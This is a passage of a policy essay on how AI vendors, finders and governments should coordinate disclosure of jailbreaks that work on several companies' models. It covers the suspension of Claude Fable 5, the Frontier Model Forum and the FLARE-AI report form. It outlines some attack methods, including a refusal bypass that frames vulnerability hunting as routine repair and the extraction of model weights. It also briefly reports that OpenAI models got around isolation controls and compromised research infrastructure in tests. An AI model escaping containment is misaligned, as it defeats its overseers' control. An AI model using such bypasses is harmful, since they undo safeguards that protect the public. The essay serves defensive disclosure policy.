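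Suppose an attack works on models from companies A, B and C, and B's model gives the most dangerous help. Each company needs ten days to build and test a filter, and the details become public on day 30. An outside researcher finds the attack in the first two rows of the table, and company A finds it in the third. The last column adds up the days each company holds the secret.

| Order of notice | A protected | B protected | C protected | Company-days of secrecy |
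|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on day 0 | Day 10 | Day 10 | Day 10 | 90 |
| B on day 0, the others on day 10 | Day 20 | Day 10 | Day 20 | 70 |
| A protects itself, then tells the others on day 10 | Day 10 | Day 20 | Day 20 | 70 |

Both staggered orders reduce the last column by the same amount, and both leave two companies' users exposed for an extra ten days, but they differ in which companies wait. When A protects itself first, the most dangerous model stays vulnerable for ten more days only because A was the one that found the attack.

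The saving also disappears if publication is pushed back. If the researcher in the second row also gave the late recipients a full 30 days, publication would move to day 40 and the total would rise to 100 company-days, more than with simultaneous notice. So for a few vendors with similar models, telling everyone at once is the better default. Staggering makes sense when one model is much more dangerous than the rest, or when the finder has a specific reason to expect a leak from one recipient.

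### When the finder is also a vendor

A vendor that finds a transferable attack has the same conflict of interest as Anthropic had with many-shot jailbreaking, and it also decides when its own fix is finished. If the attack becomes public before competitors have fixed it, the finder's product will be the one that resists it. A security team can act in good faith and still protect its own customers before it writes to competitors, because that is what its employer pays it to do.

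The usual argument for waiting to notify other companies, that the finder must first understand a fix, has some merit. A vague report wastes the recipients' time, and describing an attack with no idea of how to stop it spreads knowledge of the attack without helping anyone defend against it. A finder that has already built a filter can tell others which training examples helped and how many harmless requests the filter blocked by mistake.

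But understanding a fix takes less time than finishing one. The company needs to reproduce the attack, work out roughly why it succeeds and perhaps try one defence, but it doesn't need to have deployed that defence to all its customers. Companies draw the line between allowed and forbidden requests in different places, so a rival will have to adapt the fix anyway and is better off starting early. The reply therefore justifies a delay of days for analysis, but not one that lasts until the finder's own product is safe.

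A vendor could make the order of notice easy to check by publishing the dates on which it confirmed the attack, told each competitor and released its own filter. Anthropic did not publish these dates for many-shot jailbreaking, nor did Microsoft for Skeleton Key.

### Meltdown and Spectre, 2017–18

The best-known embargo across competing companies covered Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in computer processors. Modern processors predict which instructions a program will need next and start running them early. The flaws in this process let a malicious program read other programs' data, such as passwords. Jann Horn of Project Zero, Google's security research team, reported them to the chip designers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Other researchers, including a team at Graz University of Technology in Austria, found them independently.

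Project Zero normally gave vendors 90 days before disclosing a flaw. This time the companies agreed to disclose on 9 January 2018, 222 days after Horn's report, because the repairs involved operating systems, cloud services and the processors' internal code.

The secret came out shortly before the planned disclosure date. Developers of Linux, the open-source operating system, had to make their changes in public, and outsiders noticed that they were rushing through a large change that would slow computers down, without fully explaining why. On 2 January, The Register, a technology news site, reported that Intel's chips had a serious design flaw. Google and the other finders published the next day, six days ahead of schedule.

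The order of notice caused as much trouble as the leak. Large technology companies had months to prepare, while some smaller cloud providers found out when the public did. Intel told members of Congress in February 2018 that it had not informed the US government's computer emergency team before the news became public. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had warned some customers before the news broke, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. CERT/CC had no advance notice either. It first advised people to replace the processor, but soon changed its advice to installing the updates.

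Google was in the position of company A in the example above, since it ran a large cloud business on the affected chips. It told the chip designers at the start instead of waiting until its own product was safe. But by the time the public heard, Google had already updated its cloud systems, and a small competitor had not begun.

Jailbreaks rarely need anything like seven months, because a vendor can change a filter on its own servers. How the secret got out is more relevant, because the repair itself revealed the flaw. A new filter might do the same if users notice that a chatbot has begun to refuse a certain kind of request and try that request on a rival's chatbot. Vendors therefore have another reason to release their fixes at about the same time.

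### The model-extraction work, 2023–24

Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the 2023 suffix paper, later worked on a different attack that affected several AI companies. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that a customer could work out some of a closed model's weights by sending many ordinary queries and analysing the numbers that came back. The team recovered the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20.

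"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model", published in March 2024, reports that the researchers told every service they knew to be vulnerable to their attack. They also told several popular services that were not vulnerable to this exact attack, in case a variant worked there. They asked OpenAI's permission before extracting the weights, checked the results with the company and then deleted the data. OpenAI and Google had both changed their programming interfaces to make the attack harder by the time the paper came out.

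In a related disclosure with a clearer timetable, Carlini and other researchers told OpenAI on 30 August 2023 that they could make ChatGPT repeat passages of its training data. They published the finding on 28 November, 90 days later.

The model-extraction case went well partly because it was easier to handle than a jailbreak. The vendors could limit the attack by changing which numbers their interfaces returned. They also had a strong reason to act quickly, because the attack exposed their own trade secrets, whereas a jailbreak mostly harms other people. And both of the main companies affected had staff who co-wrote the paper, so nobody had to find out whom to notify.

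### Choosing a length

AI companies' notice has ranged from a few days before the 2023 suffix paper to 90 days for OpenAI in the training-data case. The notice period should depend on how long a competent vendor needs to build and check a filter. Sangfor needs about 16 hours. Anthropic had a new filter for Claude Fable 5 within 18 days of the model's suspension, while also negotiating with a government.

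CERT/CC's 45 days would therefore be more than long enough for most jailbreaks, and 30 days would probably be enough for many. This is a judgement from two cases, neither of which involved a universal jailbreak on several companies' models. A finder could start with a fixed publication date and agree in advance on what would change it. The finder would publish earlier if the method leaked or attackers were already using it. A vendor could reasonably ask for an extra week or two if it can show a half-tested filter and a date for finishing it.

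Some vendors already accept a deadline when they report flaws in other people's software. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company aims to tell maintainers as soon as possible and to follow the industry's standard 90-day deadline. People who report biological jailbreaks to Anthropic through its paid programme get no such deadline.

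### How a bounty can stop a finder from telling a second vendor

Suppose a researcher in OpenAI's biological-risk programme submits a jailbreak that also works on Claude. The OpenAI agreement, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote it, covers "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications", so sending the same prompt to Anthropic could break it. If the researcher starts with Anthropic's biological programme instead, its terms forbid disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without express consent.

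Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is legally ambiguous whether these terms forbid reporting to another developer. On a plain reading of the Anthropic clause, a competitor's security team is outside the programme, so the researcher would need permission. The researcher can ask, but may not get an answer in time. Someone in both programmes might need each company's consent to talk to the other.

The clause also conflicts with Anthropic's general disclosure policy, which asks anyone who finds a shared flaw to report it to every affected company. A researcher who joins the biological programme and then follows that policy risks breaking the programme's rules.

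Anthropic announced its cyber jailbreak programme on 30 June 2026, along with the return of Fable 5. It works differently from the two biological programmes. The table compares the terms of all three, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe them.

| | OpenAI, biological risk | Anthropic, biological risk | Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
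| Non-disclosure agreement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reports to other affected vendors | Unclear without consent | Unclear without consent | Explicitly allowed |
| Publication | Only with consent | Only with consent, even after a fix | Allowed once the finder has agreed the timing with Anthropic |
| Payment | Yes | Yes | No |

A finder with a transferable biological jailbreak must therefore choose between money and the freedom to warn everyone. The safest course is to notify the other vendors before signing anything, and to ask the company running the bounty whether notifying them affects the reward.

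#### Why vendors want secrecy

Vendors have reasonable grounds for some of this secrecy. A working prompt for biological weapons advice is dangerous until every affected company has blocked it, and the answers it produces stay dangerous after that. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that non-disclosure agreements deal with a serious risk. A bounty may also involve unreleased products. Anthropic sometimes uses its programme to test filters it hopes to launch later, and would not want participants to describe them in public.

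Even the clause on resolved jailbreaks has a possible defence, since a published example could help someone find gaps in the new filter.

These are good arguments against publishing prompts, but they are much weaker against telling a second vendor in confidence. That vendor can agree to the same embargo, and its users have no protection until it hears of the attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, allow a general description after a fix or a set period, and make exceptions for governments and other affected developers. Those exceptions would remove the main obstacle to coordination with little loss of secrecy.

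They also argue that the difference between Anthropic's programmes reflects outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk, since the open programme appeared just after a government had forced Fable 5 offline over a cyber jailbreak. The timing is consistent with this, but biology may also deserve stricter rules, because protecting a population against a new pathogen takes longer than patching a known software vulnerability. That would justify strict handling of the material, but it would not explain why a finder cannot tell Google.

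Anthropic has loosened a similar rule before. Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models so they can find software flaws. Partners at first had to keep their findings inside the programme, but Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic now let them share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, subject to responsible disclosure.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5, June 2026

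The Fable 5 case shows what can happen when nobody has agreed on an order of notice. Anthropic released two versions of the same model on Tuesday 9 June 2026, and both were offline by Friday night. Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, was for a small number of Glasswing partners.

#### What is well established

Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 after its release and wrote a report on how to get past its safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure who read the report at Anthropic's request, described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the model code containing vulnerabilities, some already public and some planted. It refused to look for security problems but complied when they presented the work as routine repair. They then turned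 its output into scripts that tested the repairs, a process they did by hand in several steps.

Officials learned of the report from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. According to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, Jassy mentioned the finding on Thursday 11 June, during a call with the White House that had been arranged to discuss something else. Officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. This account comes from two unnamed people familiar with Amazon, but other news organisations also reported that Jassy had spoken to officials, and Amazon has not denied it.

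Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Axios did not name them or say what they had found.

The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and required government approval before any foreign national, in any country, could use either model. US export law treats giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone by about 10 p.m.

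Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, once Anthropic had its new filter. Fable 5 was available to the public again on 1 July.

#### What people dispute

The published accounts do not establish how long Anthropic had the report before officials heard of it. Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. Three days later, Herrera and Nolan wrote that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" before Jassy's call. Even if Amazon wrote to Anthropic within hours of the release, Anthropic had at most about two days before Jassy spoke to the White House.

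It is also unclear why Amazon ran the tests. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. If the government did ask, Amazon was answering a client's question as well as disclosing a flaw, and staying silent would have been odd.

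The two sides also give different accounts of Friday. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Officials told Politico that they had begged the company for hours and used export controls as a last resort. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and no details of the threat. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking says Anthropic at first held that there was no real issue. A source close to the company denies in the same article that it refused to resolve the matter.

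Parts of both accounts could be true. Amodei argued during the calls that the bypass was narrow, and an official who wanted the model withdrawn could easily have heard that as a refusal. But the accounts conflict on when the talks began, and neither side has published a record of the calls.

Officials and Anthropic also disagreed about the evidence. On the night of the suspension, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, though it had reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the order. A senior White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered. Verification would show that the technique worked, which Anthropic did not deny, but it would not settle Anthropic's objection that the technique gave attackers nothing new.

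The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the export limits. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one unnamed person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this with it. Officials were already uneasy about Mythos. Some weeks earlier, they had asked Anthropic to cut off a foreign telecommunications company that they suspected of Chinese ties. If suspicion about the China-linked group drove the decision, the handling of Amazon's report mattered less than it appeared to.

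Amazon's interests make its conduct hard to interpret. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, according to GeekWire, and it sells access to Claude through its cloud service. The investment and sales gave it a financial reason to keep the matter quiet, but hosting the model also gave it a reason to worry about what its customers could do with it. Nothing in the public record shows that Amazon wanted the model shut down.

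#### What an agreed order would have changed

If Amazon did go to Anthropic first, it followed the usual order for reporting software flaws. But the companies and the government had not agreed how long to wait between that report and the next step. A rule might have required Amazon to send its written report on the same day to Anthropic and to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing centre. It might also have given Anthropic three working days to reproduce the result and reply in writing.

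Such a rule would have produced a dated record of who knew what on Thursday, so nobody would now have to rely on unnamed sources. Technical staff would also have seen the report before cabinet members had to decide. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, which helped most in judging how serious the finding was, appeared in full only on 30 June, but officials could have had a rough version within days.

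Other developers might have helped with that comparison, which included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. If Amazon had also sent the report to OpenAI, OpenAI could have told officials whether it considered the behaviour a flaw or ordinary help with software. Instead, the government treated the behaviour as a threat from one company's model.

CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) makes a similar case. The Washington think tank recommends that the AI testing centre and the National Security Agency run a standing process to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on models from across the industry, judge its severity and share the results within government. This would have directly addressed the argument over evidence. However, the agencies would also authorise public disclosure, and a finder who needs their permission to publish is in much the same position as one who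 has signed a non-disclosure agreement.

An order of notice would not have settled the disagreement between Anthropic and the officials about whether the behaviour was dangerous, because both had the essential facts by Friday afternoon. Moussouris thought the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed without making the model worse for defenders, so Anthropic might have used its three days to explain why it would not attempt a fix. A rule among companies also could not stop a chief executive from answering a question from the White House, or stop the government from acting on intelligence about China.

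Telling only the vendor for a long period would also have been a mistake. If the jailbreak had let ordinary users attack banks, no official would have accepted that Amazon had to wait 45 days before saying so. For severe findings, notifying the vendor and a technical government body at the same time is easier to defend than notifying the vendor alone, provided the government body must review the vendor's reply before anyone orders a shutdown.

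The secrecy in this case also ended before the fix. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Moussouris, she described the method on her company's website, and Fortune repeated it on 15 June, two weeks before the new filter was ready. The early disclosure did little harm, because the model was offline and other models could do the same work. Early disclosure of a serious attack on several companies' models could expose all of them. An agreement on notice should therefore specify whom a vendor may consult during the embargo and whether the finder must approve.

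Anthropic has since promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks, share its new safeguards for testing and staff its main reporting channels around the clock. That commitment does not mention warning other developers, and other companies may find it hard to copy. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. A company has a reason to delay reporting if it expects a 90-minute ultimatum to follow, and a finder that competes with the vendor has a reason to tell the government first.

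## Sharing between AI companies

Anthropic argued in 2023 that AI companies should warn one another about significant risks, nearly three years before it promised to warn the US government about significant jailbreaks. The British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, including how they handled vulnerability reports, before its AI summit that November. Anthropic replied that developers needed a process for telling each other about any significant risks they found and how to reduce them. It was piloting one with other companies, which it did not name, and it acknowledged that nobody yet knew what good practice looked like.

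### Why tell a competitor directly

AI companies already employ the people who reproduce attacks and build filters, and a coordinator would have to send them the report anyway.

Direct contact can also save time. An engineer at Anthropic who finds that an attack works on Gemini could tell a counterpart at Google the same morning. If Google could update a filter in about 16 hours, as Sangfor does, its users would have some protection the next day. If the report instead went through a coordinator that took two days to read it and find the right contact, they would wait about 64 hours.

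Sharing a jailbreak report with other AI companies adds little to what a thief could take from them, because they already hold more dangerous material than most such reports contain, including models without safety training. But a company cannot assume that its competitors will keep a working attack secure. OpenAI said that in July 2026 its models got around isolation controls during internal tests and compromised parts of its research infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears Sunset* (2026). A coordinator's files might be no safer, though.

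### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies set up in July 2023, runs the main channel for this kind of sharing. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), its director told a US House committee that the Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025, after about a year of work by their experts and lawyers.

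The Frontier Model Forum had already tried out some briefings. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says the Forum helped notify researchers at other member companies about several jailbreaks that Anthropic published. It does not name the jailbreaks, but many-shot jailbreaking may well have been one.

The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, including jailbreaks and data poisoning (tampering with the material a model learns from);
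- threats, such as who is trying to break into or manipulate a model, and how;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or hacking.

The Forum intends the agreement for serious risks to national security and public safety. It clearly covers jailbreaks that produce chemical weapons advice, but not ones that produce insults. It is unclear from the published summaries whether it covers large-scale fraud.

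The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which a company may use information it receives through the Forum. They include improving safeguards, testing models, training a model to close a known safety gap, and finding weaknesses in the company's own systems. All nine concern safety or security, so a company that learned through the Forum of a jailbreak that works on a competitor's model could not use it in a sales pitch.

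These limits also help the companies comply with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Six companies that meet to discuss jailbreaks could easily drift into discussing prices or release dates. Even an agreement to block the same requests might look like a decision not to compete on how permissive their models are. The Forum says it built legal and technical systems to keep the exchange confidential, comply with antitrust law and protect the companies' intellectual property. It has not explained how the technical system works, such as who at each company can open a file or how long the file is kept.

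#### What the companies have shared

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including "jailbreak repositories". They had also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance for handling biology and cybersecurity requests whose purpose could be legitimate or harmful. Three months later, the Forum said the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

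None of these documents gives the number of jailbreaks shared, the time between discovery and notification, or an example of an attack that one member reported and another then blocked. A repository is useful for training filters, but sharing one doesn't show that anybody has sent an urgent warning about a new attack. The Forum describes information sharing as an ongoing exchange, separate from responding to incidents in real time. Its published terms set no deadline for telling other members about a transferable jailbreak.

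The most specific report of the channel in use concerns distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, rather than jailbreaks. According to *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a commentary relaying Bloomberg's reporting, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google said in April 2026 that they were using the Forum against Chinese companies that copy their models this way. If the report is accurate, it shows that direct competitors can share sensitive information. But distillation, like the model-extraction attack, threatens their own business, so they have more reason to hurry than they do with a jailbreak.

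### What the US government has planned

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025, after two exercises with AI companies and other organisations. The playbook explains what a company should tell CISA about an incident or vulnerability involving an AI system, and how CISA may pass the information on. Sharing is voluntary. Because the playbook covers the security of computer systems, it is better suited to an attack that makes an AI assistant leak a customer's files than to one that makes a chatbot explain how to make a nerve agent.

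Six months later, the White House used its AI Action Plan to propose something more permanent, an information sharing and analysis centre for AI (AI-ISAC). Companies in industries such as banking and healthcare already exchange warnings about attacks through such centres. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the new one would be the first devoted to a technology instead of an industry, and that it could help warn businesses about threats including vulnerabilities in AI models. The plan put the Department of Homeland Security in charge of setting it up with two other bodies, including the government's AI testing centre.

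In February 2026, CISA official Nick Andersen said the proposal was still "a pre-decisional memo" with no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He said the government did not want to duplicate what private companies already had. Some of those companies' representatives doubt that a new body is needed. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC, the technology industry's own centre, argued for using existing centres. Meserole told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster than starting new institutions. Both speak for organisations that a new centre might compete with. There was still no public report of a launch by mid-November 2026.

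The government did create a different body that summer, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. It coordinates the repair of ordinary flaws that AI models have found in other people's software, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Because AI developers take part, it is easily mistaken for a channel for jailbreaks.

A White House AI task force may change this. On 12 November, it discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to EconoTimes, which cited Reuters. It adopted no rule. CISA, which wrote the playbook and would have a large part in any AI-ISAC, has been missing from public discussion of the task force, according to *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026).

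| Arrangement | Who takes part | Jailbreaks covered? | Position in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six AI companies | Yes, for serious risks | In use since March 2025; no figures published |
| CISA playbook | Companies that make or use AI, with CISA | Mainly those that threaten computer systems | Published January 2025; voluntary |
| AI-ISAC | AI companies, infrastructure operators and government | Possibly | No launch reported |
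| Gold Eagle | Government, AI developers and infrastructure operators | No | Created in 2026 |

#### Uncertain legal protection

Companies that share security information in the United States rely partly on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It lets them exchange "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with one another or the government, and protects them from some lawsuits for doing so. CNAS (2026) wrote that the administration's approach to AI risks depends heavily on the voluntary cooperation this law makes possible.

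The law doesn't fit many jailbreaks well, because its definitions are about protecting computer systems and the information in them. A jailbreak that produces chemical weapons advice may harm neither. The law has also come close to lapsing. FDD (2026) reported that Congress gave it a short extension to 30 January 2026, and the latest extension expires on 11 December.

Companies have already lost a second form of protection. An older government council for infrastructure companies let executives discuss security incidents without worrying about antitrust or regulatory trouble. Its replacement has no such protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. AI companies understandably want lawyers to define what they may share. On 4 June, Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on antitrust and export controls.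 Eight days later, the government used export controls to suspend Claude Fable 5.

### Vendors outside the Forum

The Forum's agreement leaves out some companies that may most need a warning. SpaceXAI is not a member, and FAR.AI found more universal jailbreaks on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 than on the other three models it tested. Microsoft's Skeleton Key attack worked on models from six companies, including Mistral and Cohere, which are not members either. A warning sent only to Forum members would not have reached either of them.

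The Forum's published terms may even stop a member from using shared information to warn another company, since that is not among the nine permitted uses. If OpenAI told Google about a jailbreak through the Forum, and Google found that it also worked on Grok, Google might need OpenAI's consent before telling SpaceXAI. The full agreement may deal with this, but the Forum has published only summaries.

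The Forum describes its current membership as a first step. It says its members are the companies at the frontier of AI development, and that a narrow agreement brings together the teams who build defences. Keeping the group small also limits the risk of a leak, which grows with each extra recipient.

But this is a reason to limit who receives the report of a particular attack. The Forum could admit twenty companies and still send each report only to those it affects. Antitrust law is a better reason to restrict what companies discuss than who may join. It could even count against a closed group, since a smaller competitor might complain that the largest companies were denying it valuable security information.

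In February, the Frontier Model Forum said it planned to try sharing information with non-members, beginning with other frontier AI companies. In May it was still working on this, and it has not named any company that has joined the trial. Meanwhile, some non-members have helped found another group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Raj describes in *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir* as a project to build and share open-source security tools. Its 37 founders include SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI. Microsoft is the only founder that also belongs to the Forum, so it could pass a warning between the two groups, though it is not obliged to.

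### Reports from outside finders

An independent researcher cannot submit a jailbreak to the Forum, because only member companies take part. The researcher can report it to one member and hope the company tells the rest. This would be reasonable if members had promised to pass such reports on, but the Forum has announced no such promise.

The Forum has a reason not to take reports from everyone. Meserole wants sharing channels to focus on information that companies can act on, so that important warnings do not get lost. A member's security team can discard vague or mistaken reports and send on the rest. But the company that receives a report then decides what its competitors hear, and a researcher who disagrees has nobody at the Forum to ask.

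The Forum could still help where a bounty agreement may stop a researcher from warning a second vendor. A researcher's promise of secrecy does not necessarily bind the company that receives the report. If OpenAI is free to share a jailbreak reported to its biology programme, it could send the details to Anthropic the same day. The companies could fix much of the problem by promising in their bounty terms to share such jailbreaks with each other and to tell the researcher when they have done so.

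### Would competitors really share?

A vendor that finds a transferable attack can gain by protecting its own product before telling its rivals. If the agreement to share is voluntary, it can choose never to tell them, and they will probably not find out. Telling them would also mean admitting that its own model had the flaw.

But members also have a common interest in avoiding a disaster. The government's response to one jailbreak of Fable 5 took a model off the market, and a real attack that used any company's chatbot could bring restrictions on all of them. A company that shares today can also expect help later. This reciprocity works better in a small group that meets regularly, because six companies can notice if one of them never contributes. That is probably a better argument for limiting membership than antitrust is.

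When a company reports no attacks, its competitors can't easily tell whether it has found nothing or is hiding what it found. A company with a strong testing team may also conclude that it shares more than it receives. Anthropic and Microsoft have both told competitors about jailbreaks, which is mildly encouraging, but the record would not include any jailbreaks that companies kept to themselves.

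The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing group exposes them to reporting requirements. The Forum has an interest in saying so, because its members would bear any legal duty to share, but the worry is plausible. As a milder remedy, members could agree to notify affected companies within, say, three working days of confirming an attack, and to record the dates with the Forum's staff. If someone else later found the same attack, the staff could check who had known about it and when.

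### No public figures

Outsiders cannot verify that the Forum's agreement works. A contributor to an online discussion complained in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* that, without the full agreement, there was no way to tell whether or how the Forum enforces it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the channel and want companies to use it heavily, much as carmakers share crash data from self-driving vehicles. They also ask for public information on how much companies use it.

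The need for secrecy is a good reason to withhold the attacks themselves, and perhaps the names of the affected companies, but a much weaker reason to withhold totals. Twice a year, the Forum could publish the number of transferable jailbreaks its members had shared, the typical time from confirmation to notice, and how many recipients had put a defence in place within 30 days. Attackers would learn almost nothing from these figures. With only six members, a very small total might let readers guess which company was involved, but the Forum could delay the figures or combine several periods.

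## Standard flaw reports and databases

Several groups have tried to make reporting easier for finders outside the Frontier Model Forum by using standard forms and shared databases. These tools can do three jobs that people often confuse. Intake is collecting a report with enough detail for somebody to act on it, routing is getting the report to the people who can change the affected models, and publication is keeping a record that anyone can read.

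When a dangerous jailbreak is routed to vendors, it needs to stay secret until they have built their filters, but a public record reveals it. A service may also do one of these jobs well and not attempt the others. A finder who enters a jailbreak in a public database might assume that its staff will warn the vendors, even if the staff have no process for doing so.

### What twelve reporting systems ask for

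Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (March 2025) proposed a standard flaw report and a centre to route it. FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, grew out of that work. To design it, Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Four of the systems belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the rest to security bodies and groups that collect reports about any company's AI. The OECD's system is a framework that some governments use internally but that is not yet open to the public.

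Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports: Anthropic's vulnerability form, CERT/CC's form and the AI Incident Database. Anonymity matters to finders because testing a model for harmful answers can break the vendor's usage policy. Anthropic's form runs on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform that began requiring researchers to verify their identities in the third quarter of 2026, according to *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026). If the new rule covers Anthropic's form, only two of the systems now allow anonymous reports.

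Eight systems, including Anthropic's, Google's and one of OpenAI's, had a stated process for sharing flaw reports with other organisations. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have had the same flaw.

The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and the number of required fields ranged from 4 on OpenAI's security form to about 20 on CISA's. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, although recipients said they needed to know this to decide which reports to handle first. A vendor that doesn't know a jailbreak is about to be published may not handle the report until afterward.

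Experts who find flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem. FLARE-AI's designers settled on six required fields and up to 30 in total, and the form shows only the questions relevant to the case.

Some of the paper's authors work for organisations whose systems it compares, including CERT/CC, Google and the groups behind two of the databases. FLARE-AI is also in the comparison, and it covers more categories of information than any other system. Readers can check the counts against the forms, but the team chose the criteria while designing FLARE-AI to do well on them.

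### Following one jailbreak through FLARE-AI

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets chatbots from three companies, A, B and C, to give instructions for making explosives. She hasn't tried it on company D's chatbot. A small firm has built a tutoring product on B's model. As far as she knows, nobody has used the jailbreak to hurt anyone.

FLARE-AI's form opens with three yes-or-no questions. The person reporting the flaw answers that it has not yet caused harm, that someone with bad intent could use it, and that it does not involve child sexual abuse material. If she had answered yes to the question about abuse material, the form would have stopped the report and directed her to the authorities, because possessing or sending such material can be a crime. Her other two answers determine which of four kinds of report she writes: a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability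 or a hazard. Hers should be a vulnerability report, since an attacker could exploit the flaw but apparently none has.

People can answer even these questions incorrectly. Longpre and colleagues' sample report on the 2024 model-extraction attack classifies the attack as having caused real-world harm. A database that relied on this answer would count an experiment done with OpenAI's permission as an incident.

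The researcher can then enter her contact details, but if she stays anonymous, vendors can't ask her follow-up questions. She selects the affected products and versions, and FLARE-AI displays the usage policies that the flaw might violate. She describes the jailbreak, picks the kinds of harm it could cause, and rates their severity separately for individuals and for society, because a little damage to each user can add up to a lot across millions of them.

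Most of the remaining fields are optional, but the steps to reproduce the jailbreak and the researcher's publication plans matter a great deal here. Each vendor can use the steps to test the jailbreak and the plans to see how long it has before she publishes.

Some researchers who tried early versions of the report form asked whether, for a flaw that affected many models, they should select every model or say how widespread the flaw was across companies. The sample report has room for a list of systems, but only one severity rating and one estimate of how common the flaw is. If a jailbreak works nine times in ten on one model and twice in ten on another, the researcher should give both rates in the description.

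FLARE-AI turns her answers into a machine-readable report with a fixed label for each answer. Software at company A can then pick out the model version or publication date and send the report to the right team before anyone reads it. One of the two formats, JSON-LD, also links the labels to shared definitions, so programs at different organisations interpret them the same way. The system can convert reports into the formats that CERT/CC and some databases use.

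On the last screen, she can download the report and choose who receives it. A, B and C are already selected because she named their models, and CERT/CC presumably is too because this is a security problem. D is missing because she didn't name its model. The tutoring firm is probably missing too, since Longpre and colleagues left it to future work to handle flaws that spread from one company's model into other products.

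She also needs to check the list for public databases. Zhu and colleagues say that FLARE-AI may preselect databases along with developers and coordinators. It is designed to send incident databases only public information and developers the full technical details. Even so, she would be wise to deselect the databases until the embargo ends, because attackers could learn from a short public description that three named chatbots had a weakness worth looking for.

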